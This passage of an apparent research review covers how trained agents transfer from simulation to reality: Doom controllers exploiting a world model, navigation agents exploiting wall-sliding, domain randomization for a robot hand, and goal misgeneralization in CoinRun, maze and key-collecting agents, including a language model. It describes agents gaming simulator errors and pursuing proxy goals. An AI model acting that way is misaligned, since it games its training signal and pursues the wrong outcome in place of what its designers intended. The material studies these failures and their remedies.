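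Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the compressor and the recurrent network on them. The recurrent network could then run an imagined game by using its own predictions as input. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 controllers per generation, each in 16 imagined games, and used average survival time as fitness. The controllers did not play the real game until the final test.

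### Monsters that never fired

In early experiments, evolution produced a controller that survived without having to dodge. In some imagined games, the way it moved kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear.

This trick does not work in the real game. The world model had learned only from random play, so an unusual pattern of movement could lead to situations where its predictions were wrong. A fireball in the simulated game was also only a pattern in the model's numbers, so it could disappear in the next prediction.

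Access to the model's hidden state made the exploit easier to find. A human player sees only the screen, but the controller also received the hidden state, which is the memory the model used to generate the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The hidden state contained 1,024 numbers, and all but 64 of the controller's weights applied to them, so selection could tune the controller's movements to the memory patterns that preceded a fireball.

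Removing this access would also have deprived the controller of useful information in the hidden state about what is likely to happen next. In a separate car-racing task, where the controller trained in the real environment, adding the hidden state to its inputs raised the average score from 632 to 906.

### Less predictable simulations

Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. At a low temperature, the model almost always produces the most likely next frame. At a high one, fireballs move less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. They evolved a controller at each of five temperatures (± gives the standard deviation):

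| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters did not fire whatever the player did. The model represented firing and waiting as separate possibilities, and at this temperature it never switched to firing. The controller therefore needed no exploit to score near-perfectly, and there were almost no differences between candidates for selection to act on. In the real game, the controller scored slightly below random play, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

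Raising the temperature to 1.15 made the imagined game harder than the real one, and the controller that evolved there survived longer in the real game than in training. At 1.30, scores fell in both games because the imagined one had become too erratic to learn from. The controller evolved at 1.30 played more consistently, though, and still just passed the threshold of 750 in the real game.

Raising the temperature makes the model harder to exploit but less realistic. Scores inside the model are no guide to the best temperature, since they were highest at 0.10, where the real score was lowest. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing in the real game. Extra randomness is not always safe either, as the Khepera that relied on doubled noise showed.

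Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report in *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce the temperature results, so the exact figures should also be treated with some caution. They instead switched off a random selection of the world model's connections at every step, so that the controller trained in a huge number of slightly different models. This raised the average score in the real Doom game from 849 to 933 over 1,000 trials. The altered models predicted no better than the original, so the gain probably came from their variety.

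### Whether the controller aimed to survive

The controller evolved at 0.10 gives no evidence of any goal. Every movement was equally safe during its training, so selection did not favor responding to fireballs.

The controller that made fireballs disappear is a harder case. It reacted to forming fireballs and stayed alive, so an observer who watched only the imagined game might have concluded that its goal was to survive. In the real game, it could no longer survive by making fireballs disappear, but dodging was still possible. Ha and Schmidhuber say that policies of this kind fail in the real environment, but they give no separate score for this controller and do not describe how it moved there.

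On that evidence, the controller had only a habit of moving in ways that prevented fireballs in one learned simulation. Its fixed weights linked certain memory patterns to certain movements, and it could be selected even if those movements didn't work against a fireball that kept coming. It failed outside the simulation because the artifact it relied on was gone and it had not learned to dodge.

One could also argue that the controller's goal was to keep the hidden state free of fireballs. The recurrent network still runs during the real game, but it receives real frames, so the controller's movements can no longer erase a fireball. Recordings of the hidden state might show whether the controller kept trying to steer it the same way.

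The evidence of a goal is better for the controller evolved at 1.15, which avoided fireballs both in the real game and in a model that could not keep track of the number of monsters. Its goal may have been to survive or just to avoid fireballs, and both would produce the same behavior when fireballs are the only danger. Testing it in a version of the game where the player has to pass close to a fireball to escape something worse could show which goal it had.

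### Navigation agents that slid along walls

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator in the same way. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied agents trained in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. Each agent was given the position of a target point relative to itself and had to use camera images to reach it, stopping within 20 cm.

When an agent hit a wall in Habitat, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games. The simulator measured the distance travelled in that step as a straight line, even if the line passed through the wall. Agents learned to exploit this and sometimes recorded paths shorter than the shortest possible route. A real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact.

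To measure the effect, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room in three layouts and ran nine agents in both the real room and its simulated copy, with 405 runs in each. They then looked for the simulator settings under which the same agents' simulated scores best predicted their real ones. The best settings matched the original ones except that sliding was off.

| Measure across the nine agents | Sliding on | Sliding off |
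|---|---|---|
| Correlation between simulated and real success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation between simulated and real path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs ranked in the wrong order by path efficiency (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is large, but Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine agents and the same room they used to measure it. The correlations might be lower with other agents or in other rooms.

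Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but their results were less severe. On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding had an average path efficiency of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The groups also differed in the motor noise used in training, so this doesn't show that sliding helped. In simulated homes and offices, turning sliding off cut average efficiency by 44% for the agents trained with it and by 27% for the others.

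These agents had lost a shortcut but often still reached the target by routes that worked on the real robot. They are therefore much better evidence that a goal persisted than the Doom controller, which relied on fireballs disappearing.

Later navigation research adopted the repair. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) describes turning sliding off so that agents could not cheat. Other differences between simulation and reality remain. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) tested a different navigation system. It found its target in 45.5% of 66 real trials, compared with 53.9% in simulation. They suggest that the likely causes include undetected glass walls and the depth camera's limited range.

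### Exploitation of world models in 2025 and 2026

World models now support much longer tasks. *Physical AI* reports that Dreamer 4 learned long sequences of behaviour in Minecraft from previously recorded data. But policies can still exploit the models' errors, and there is now a proof that this possibility is very hard to eliminate.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. If J_M is a policy's expected total reward in the model and J_R is its expected total reward in reality, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

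J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_R(π′) > J_R(π).

They prove that such a pair exists whenever policies can vary continuously, unless the model and reality rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Roughly, if the rankings differ, some small change to some policy improves its score in the model and worsens it in reality. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it does not show that training will find such a change or that the loss will be large.

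They therefore also calculate how far ahead a policy can safely look. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as total variation distance. If the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is below √(ε/δ), one policy cannot score more than ε higher than another in the model and more than ε lower in reality. With a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 1 point out of a possible 100, this guarantee requires δ to be below 0.0001, and a horizon ten times longer requires δ to be a hundred times smaller at the same tolerance.

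This fits the common practice of keeping imagined runs short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans over a short horizon and replans at every step. It reports only small differences between predicted and actual reward on the one simulated task checked, swinging up a jointed pendulum.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, instead trained a policy only inside a world model, using imagined games of 1,400 steps. The policy controlled a team of five heroes in a battle game. At first it won no real games. Longer imagined games and changes to the reward raised its win rate on one side of the map to 33.7%, but further training repeatedly made the win rate collapse.

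Nothing Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse. Imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for safely gaining experience, and the reward function penalised death, so the policy became good at avoiding fights in the real game too, but won less. This is closer to goal misgeneralization than the Doom case is, although the penalty for death encouraged part of that behaviour.

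Kieto used two main remedies:

- The world model kept training on the policy's latest real games. Before this, it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as actually fell in the policy's games, although it had been accurate on its original data. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.16.
- A penalty discouraged the policy from drifting away from the version that had done best in real games. A new version replaced that reference only after winning more real games on fresh starting conditions.

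With these changes and no penalty for death, the policy won 70.2% of 600 real games on that side. It never won on the other side, but neither did its opponent when playing against itself. In a separate comparison with the world model frozen, training in the updated model instead of the old one raised the win rate from 49.0% to 58.2%. The whole process used about 46,000 real games, so training in imagination still required real experience. In *World Models* (2018), a longer version of their paper, Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed handling harder tasks by collecting new data with the trained controller and retraining the model.

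An earlier warning may be possible in some systems. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports that DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, predicted rewards about 50 times higher than the real ones in a maze where rewards were rare. A collapse in the KL divergence, one of its training measures, predicted the failure 50,000 steps in advance. This measure normally compares the model's prediction with its estimate after a real observation, so it still depends on observations from the real environment.

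Researchers are also building safeguards into robot training. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a method that uses a separate model to score how likely an imagined sequence is to be a hallucination, then uses the score to reduce the influence of false predictions on the policy. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers World-VLA-Loop, a method that uses a policy's failures to train its world model.

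A policy that exploits errors in a learned model can still work in reality. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies inside models that generate video. Some policies learned actions that earned high predicted reward but made no sense in reality, yet these policies often still worked on the real robot. The researchers suggest that the simulated situations that triggered those actions seldom arose in reality. With prolonged training, however, policies specialised in exploiting the model's errors, and their real success rates fell. The researchers recommend keeping the policy close to its original version and stopping training when results on the real robot no longer improve.

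## A robot hand trained under many versions of physics

Thompson's circuits and the damaged six-legged robot recovered from a change in dynamics only because a new search replaced what had stopped working. A policy can also adjust without a new search if its training included many different dynamics. In the best-documented example, the AI company OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn objects, and the hand then did so in reality. OpenAI used domain randomization, which means training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. Jakobi's minimal simulations were a forerunner of this method.

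### Turning a block to a target

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used a five-fingered, tendon-driven hand with 24 degrees of freedom. A block lay on the palm, and the hand had to turn it to a target orientation without dropping it. Each success brought a new target. A trial on the real hand ended after 50 successes, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching the current target.

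The reward at time step t was the amount by which the angle between the block and its target shrank, r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}, where d_t is the angle at step t. Reaching a target added 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20. No term in the reward measured how the fingers moved, so the policy was selected for its outcomes.

The simulator was only a rough model of the hand. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated the fingertips as rigid. At the start of each training episode, the program drew new physical properties and kept them fixed until the episode ended:

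| Property | Variation around the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95% to 105% |
| Mass of the object and of the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |
| Limits of the joints' movement | Normally distributed shift, N(0, 0.15) radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | Normally distributed shift, N(0, 0.4) m/s² |

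The program also imitated effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays, slack in the motors and small random forces on the block. It added noise to the policy's observations as well. To find out which of these additions mattered, the researchers trained five policies and ran each one ten times on the real hand:

| Training in simulation | Median number of targets reached in a row on the real hand |
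|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| Without observation noise | 8.5 |
| Without varied physical properties | 2 |
| Without the imitated effects | 2 |
| No variation at all | 0 |

The policy trained without any variation failed to reach a single target in six of its ten trials. The policy trained with all the variations did far better, but its successes ranged from 1 to 50 per trial, while its median in simulation was 50. Learning the task with all the variations also took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years in the basic simulator.

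Results with other objects were weaker. After more training in simulation with an eight-sided prism, the hand reached a median of 5 targets in reality. With a sphere, it never managed more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the researchers had not varied any of the properties that govern rolling.

### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Tuning the 2018 system by hand had taken months. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let the policy's own performance set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

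1. Start with a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. Pick one property at random and fix it at the upper or lower limit of its current range. Draw the other properties from within their ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After 240 results for the same limit, take the average. If it is at least 20 targets, move the limit outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move the limit inwards.
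5. Repeat while training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

The simulated cube's size is x₀e^{0.15λ}, where x₀ is the standard size and λ is the number the method adjusts. Each step changes λ by 0.02, which moves the size limit by only about 0.3%. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, the cube's size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, its mass from 36 to 158 g, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². Policies also learned faster when the range widened gradually than when it was wide and fixed from the start.

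Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the variation as (1/d) Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ), the average logarithm of the range's width over all d properties. Here φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the limits for property i, and a higher value means broader variation. They tested the method on the block task first:

| Policy | Breadth | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
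|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

With equal training time, the policy with manually chosen ranges did slightly better than the other policy in simulation but reached only a fifth as many targets in reality. The simulated test used much the same ranges as this policy's training, which gave it an advantage.

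The second row shows how easily transfer can fail. Between the two tests, the team changed the hand in several ways, for example by extending the rubber on the fingertips. The researchers suggest that these changes, along with changes to the simulation, explain the old policy's drop from 13 to 2.

Accurate modelling still mattered even with broad variation. Better modelling of the finger joints raised the average number of face rotations on a simplified Rubik's cube from 4.8 to 14.3.

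The researchers also varied the images used to train the system that located the cube. Without this variation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images but 129° on real ones. With the variation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

### Rotating the faces of a Rubik's cube

Ordinary software worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube. The policy received one step at a time, either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. It trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

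For the measured trials, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence had 26 face rotations and 17 flips. Half of it, 22 steps, included 15 face rotations. Each policy had ten trials:

| Policy | How it sensed the face angles | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks of training | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
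| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months, narrower variation | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, broadest variation | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The best policy therefore succeeded on the hardest sequence in only two trials. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns, so the policy would probably succeed more often on typical cubes.

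The researchers also disturbed the real hand in ways its training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips under each condition. They did not count successes, so the tests don't measure how much performance the policy lost.

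### Memory that adapts to the physics

A policy trained under varied physics could learn one way of moving that works tolerably everywhere, or it could learn to detect which physics it faces and adjust. The second option requires memory, because a single observation rarely reveals an object's weight or friction. OpenAI's policies were recurrent networks, whose hidden state carried information from one step to the next even though their weights stayed fixed after training.

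In the 2018 experiments, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets on the real hand, while two policies without memory reached 3.5 and 3. Those trials took place at different times on a robot that often needed repairs, so the comparison isn't perfect. In simulation without varied physics, policies with and without memory learned the task equally well, which suggests that memory helped because the physics varied.

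Akkaya and colleagues then trained a small separate network to predict physical properties from the hidden state. At the start of an episode, it did little better than guessing. After a few seconds of handling, it predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for mass was only 50–60%. On the block task, policies trained under broader variation also stored more information about size.

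A policy's hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect its actions. To test whether the information affected this policy's actions, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each and intervened after the 10th and 30th flips. Without an intervention, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4 seconds.

| Intervention | Effect on the policy |
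|---|---|
| Erase the hidden state but keep the physics | Flips slowed down, then sped up again; almost no failures |
| Redraw the physical properties but keep the hidden state | Flips slowed down and failures rose, then both improved |
| Disable a random joint | Failures jumped, then gradually fell |

Erasing the policy's memory provides the clearest evidence. The policy slowed down even though the physics and the cube's position stayed the same, so the slowdown must have come from the lost information. The policy failed more often after a change in physics than after losing its memory, probably because it was still acting on outdated information.

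The policy adapted only partially when a joint was disabled during a trial. It never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start, and its performance in those trials never matched its performance with a fully working hand.

The researchers calculated the times only from trials that reached 50 flips, so that the average could not improve simply because trials in difficult environments ended early. The failure rates lack this safeguard, so they may have fallen partly because the policy had already failed in the hardest environments. All three interventions took place in simulation, so the evidence for adaptation on the real hand is less direct.

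### What the policy was aiming at

The hand's policy responded to what had happened, unlike the four-legged robot's fixed gait. If it turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back and then completed the original step. If a face would not move or the cube slipped, it often changed its grip and tried again. The practical test for attributing a goal to a policy is whether it finds another way to the same outcome, and this policy often did.

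Training on outcomes under varied physics gave the hand a policy that corrected its own mistakes and adapted to new dynamics, without the human-written search that the six-legged robot needed to do something similar. This is much better evidence that selection on outcomes can produce a policy that keeps a goal, although the designers still supplied the current target as an input.

The policy's goal was also narrower than solving a Rubik's cube. In the measured trials, the policy scrambled a solved cube because the software that planned the moves gave it scrambling steps. Its behaviour fits the goal of completing whichever step it receives, while the goal of solving the cube was built into the planning software.

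### The limits of varied training

Automatic randomization sets how far each property varies, but people still choose the properties, the performance thresholds and the largest variation allowed. The method cannot vary an effect that nobody has modelled. As a partial remedy, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's actions with those of a randomly generated network, a = (1 − α)a_policy + αa_random, and applied random forces in a similar way. In transfer between simulators, random networks worked better than networks trained to oppose the policy. The researchers attribute this to the random networks' greater diversity.

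*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that randomization helps when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, but does not guarantee good performance under arbitrary conditions. The rubber glove was new to the policy, but training had already included many levels of friction, so success with the glove is weaker evidence about unfamiliar physics than it may appear.

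Training with broader variation can also make a policy too cautious, because it favours actions that are safe in every version. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports this trade-off in autonomous racing. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how closely a walking humanoid followed a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 m/s with narrow training ranges, 0.20 m/s with the ranges its developers preferred and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

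Caution makes a policy's goal harder to infer from its behavior. A hand that holds a cube still after a change in physics may have lost the ability to turn it, or it may be avoiding the penalty for dropping it. Both would count equally as failures in a success rate.

Researchers are trying to reduce these drawbacks. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics first and varying only what remains uncertain. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to catch objects by running several different versions of the simulation at once, for example ten. The policy could then learn actions that suited several possible results, whereas ordinary randomization uses one version per episode. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*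 (2025) describes a policy that keeps learning on the real robot under safety constraints.

### Transfer to real robots in 2025 and 2026

Aljalbout and colleagues describe domain randomization as one of the most widely used ways to overcome the reality gap, and say it helped drones race at the level of human champions. Recent robots do much longer tasks than turning a block, often without further training in the real world.

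*FetchMan* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot trained entirely in simulation succeeded 73.3% of the time at walking to a target object and grasping it in real scenes it had not seen before. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid opened various real doors up to 31.7% faster than people operating the same robot remotely. *Zero-HLM* (2026) found that humanoid policies trained only on simulated data had a higher average success rate across three long tasks than policies trained on real data.

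Skilful hands remain harder. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared its own method with fixed and automatic randomization:

| Training method | Pick and place: simulation / reality | Manipulation in the hand: simulation / reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed randomization | 93.2% / 71.5% | 65.3% / 32.1% |
| Automatic randomization | 94.1% / 78.2% | 63.8% / 42.5% |
| DexSim2Real | 96.8% / 92.3% | 81.4% / 71.2% |

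Automatic randomization again transferred better than fixed ranges, even where it scored slightly lower in simulation. DexSim2Real averaged 78.2% over six real tasks. Its method also uses several kinds of sensor and feedback on visual realism, so the result can't be attributed to better-chosen physics alone.

Some policies for walking robots can now cope with changes to the robot's body. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for simulated robots with two, three or four legs, then ran it on real four-legged robots in several configurations without retraining it for each.

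*LocoFormer* (2025) is more informative about goals. Its policy has a long memory and was trained on many robot bodies. It controlled four real robots that were not in its training, adapting within seconds. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, the policy took tens of seconds to start walking the robot on its knees, a gait it had never used in training. When a wheeled robot could no longer roll, the policy switched to walking. In both cases, it kept the robot moving in a new way without an external search.

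None of these studies reports a measure of the policy's goal that is separate from task success. Aljalbout and colleagues list success rates, total reward and task-specific measures, such as an object's distance from its target, as the usual ways to assess transfer. They note that two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. *DAPPT* (2026) scored the success of a robot hand's motion separately from task success, in 20 real trials of each of six tasks. This can help locate a loss of skill, but it does not test whether the robot was competently pursuing another outcome.

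Such a test would need to separate outcomes that coincided in training. For the *FetchMan* robot, researchers could place a second object nearer than the target. If the robot walked up to the wrong object and grasped it cleanly, its walking and grasping skills would have transferred to reality, but its goal would not be the intended one.

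## Game agents that stayed skilful and pursued a different goal

In a video game, researchers can move an object to separate two outcomes that coincided in training. Langosco and colleagues did this with games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. They trained agents with a correct reward function, then changed the levels so that a likely proxy no longer led to the reward. The agents still moved skilfully, but often towards the proxy.

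### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. In training, moving right had earned exactly the same reward as going to the coin.

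An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the failure rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A blind rule that picked at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

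Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and made the coin invisible. The agent's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that seeing the coin had not guided it. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would, so the coin may have had some influence on theirs.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins elsewhere. Other games needed more variety in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but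 the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training, using a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where two of them worked. The algorithm compared images from 50 test levels with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. Selecting the coin function takes a single choice by a person, and further training with it raised the success rate to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions reached 65.42%. These results come from a company's test of its own undisclosed method in one game.

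### Keys without chests to open

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting the extra keys delayed its reward and so reduced the discounted total. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show which keys it has collected.

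Collecting a key earned no reward by itself. But keys were scarce in training, so an agent that collected as many as possible and sometimes visited chests did well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such proxies are easier to learn because the agent encounters them more often than the reward.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder attraction to keys in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers asked the model to reach a goal square in a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key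 in 67.3% of runs.

The key was mostly a distraction, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested that the key mattered.

It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually had more influence than colour. They also found that an agent kept some of its preference for features of its first target after further training on a different one, so its final goal can depend on its whole training history.

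### Surplus shields and vanishing trees

Shah and colleagues give further examples in which the reward was correct. In one, an agent in a grid earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples once the monsters were gone.

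The researchers trained one agent in 25-step games, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step games behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step games. The agent trained in 25-step games still collected some apples, so its goal lay between the intended one and collecting shields regardless of danger.

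In the other example, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously in an environment that was never reset. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Once it became skilful, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could never regrow on a bare plot, it wiped them out permanently.

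The tree example comes closest to a change in dynamics. The rule for regrowth stayed the same, but as the agent became more skilled, it reached conditions where chopping had different consequences. The example is a weaker case of goal misgeneralization, though, because the agent took a long time to learn sustainable chopping. It may not have known how trees grow back when few are left, and so may not meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the agent be capable of the intended task.

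### Why rare levels can matter so much

Adding a few unusual levels is easy if the designer knows which ones to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that search for such levels automatically.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the policy meets afterwards. The risk that the policy will pursue the proxy goal instead of the true one is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

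Suppose an agent earns one point for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that always goes to the cheese averages 1. Training rarely finds the best policy. If training can end with any policy that averages within 0.01 of the best, it can produce either of these two, and the corner policy will fail when the cheese is somewhere else.

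Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy scores within ε of the best training average but, after the shift, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best true score. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it.

Their alternative is to minimise the worst regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

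G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. An imaginary adversary picks the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. The policy that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any solvable level with the cheese elsewhere, however rare that level is. It is therefore nowhere near the best policy by this measure. A second theorem shows that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst regret also stays within ε of the best true score, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets later.

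Maximising the worst score would not have the same effect. If one maze has no path to the cheese, every policy's worst score is zero, so they all rank equally. Regret in that maze is also zero for every policy, so the adversary chooses mazes where a better policy would have scored higher.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires a correct reward in each. A level can include its own rules of movement, so in principle the theorem also covers changes in dynamics. But it assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and a robot usually can't see how slippery a floor is. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a modified bound that allows for regret no single policy could avoid.

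### Results of training on high-regret levels

The experiments varied only the layout and the numbers of objects. They compared domain randomization over a fixed mixture of levels with two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Results of the regret-based methods |
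|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Worked at some shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Depended heavily on how well the method estimated regret |

Nobody normally knows the best possible score in a level, so the researchers estimated regret as the best score the agent had ever achieved in the level minus its current average. They also tried an exact version, using a separate program to calculate the best possible score. With exact scores, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every share above zero that they tested, down to 0.001%.

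When ACCEL used the practical estimate of regret, it did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests environment. An agent rarely scores high by chance in a maze with few chests, so the best recorded score was too low. This made the estimated regret too low as well, so ACCEL undersampled the levels that would have corrected the agent.

All the regret-based methods except ACCEL with exact scores also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare. If training contained none, PLR could not find any to store. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

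### When the rules of movement change

The experiments with coins, keys, shields and cheese changed the layout, the number of objects or the length of the game, but not the rules of movement. The agents therefore kept their skill, and their choices gave some evidence of their goals. A change in dynamics usually makes agents less skilful, so their choices become weaker evidence of their goals.

In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) tested navigation agents in simulated apartments after changing how the agents moved or damaging their camera images. In one movement condition, a step forward drifted up to 10 degrees to one side. In another, the agent could turn only left or only right. Performance dropped significantly across the range of disturbances. The agents collided more often and had trouble ending a run successfully.

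The agents could still have reached their targets with one turning direction disabled, because eleven right turns of 30 degrees equal one left turn. But the benchmark measures only success and path length, so a low score doesn't show whether an agent was lost or heading somewhere else.

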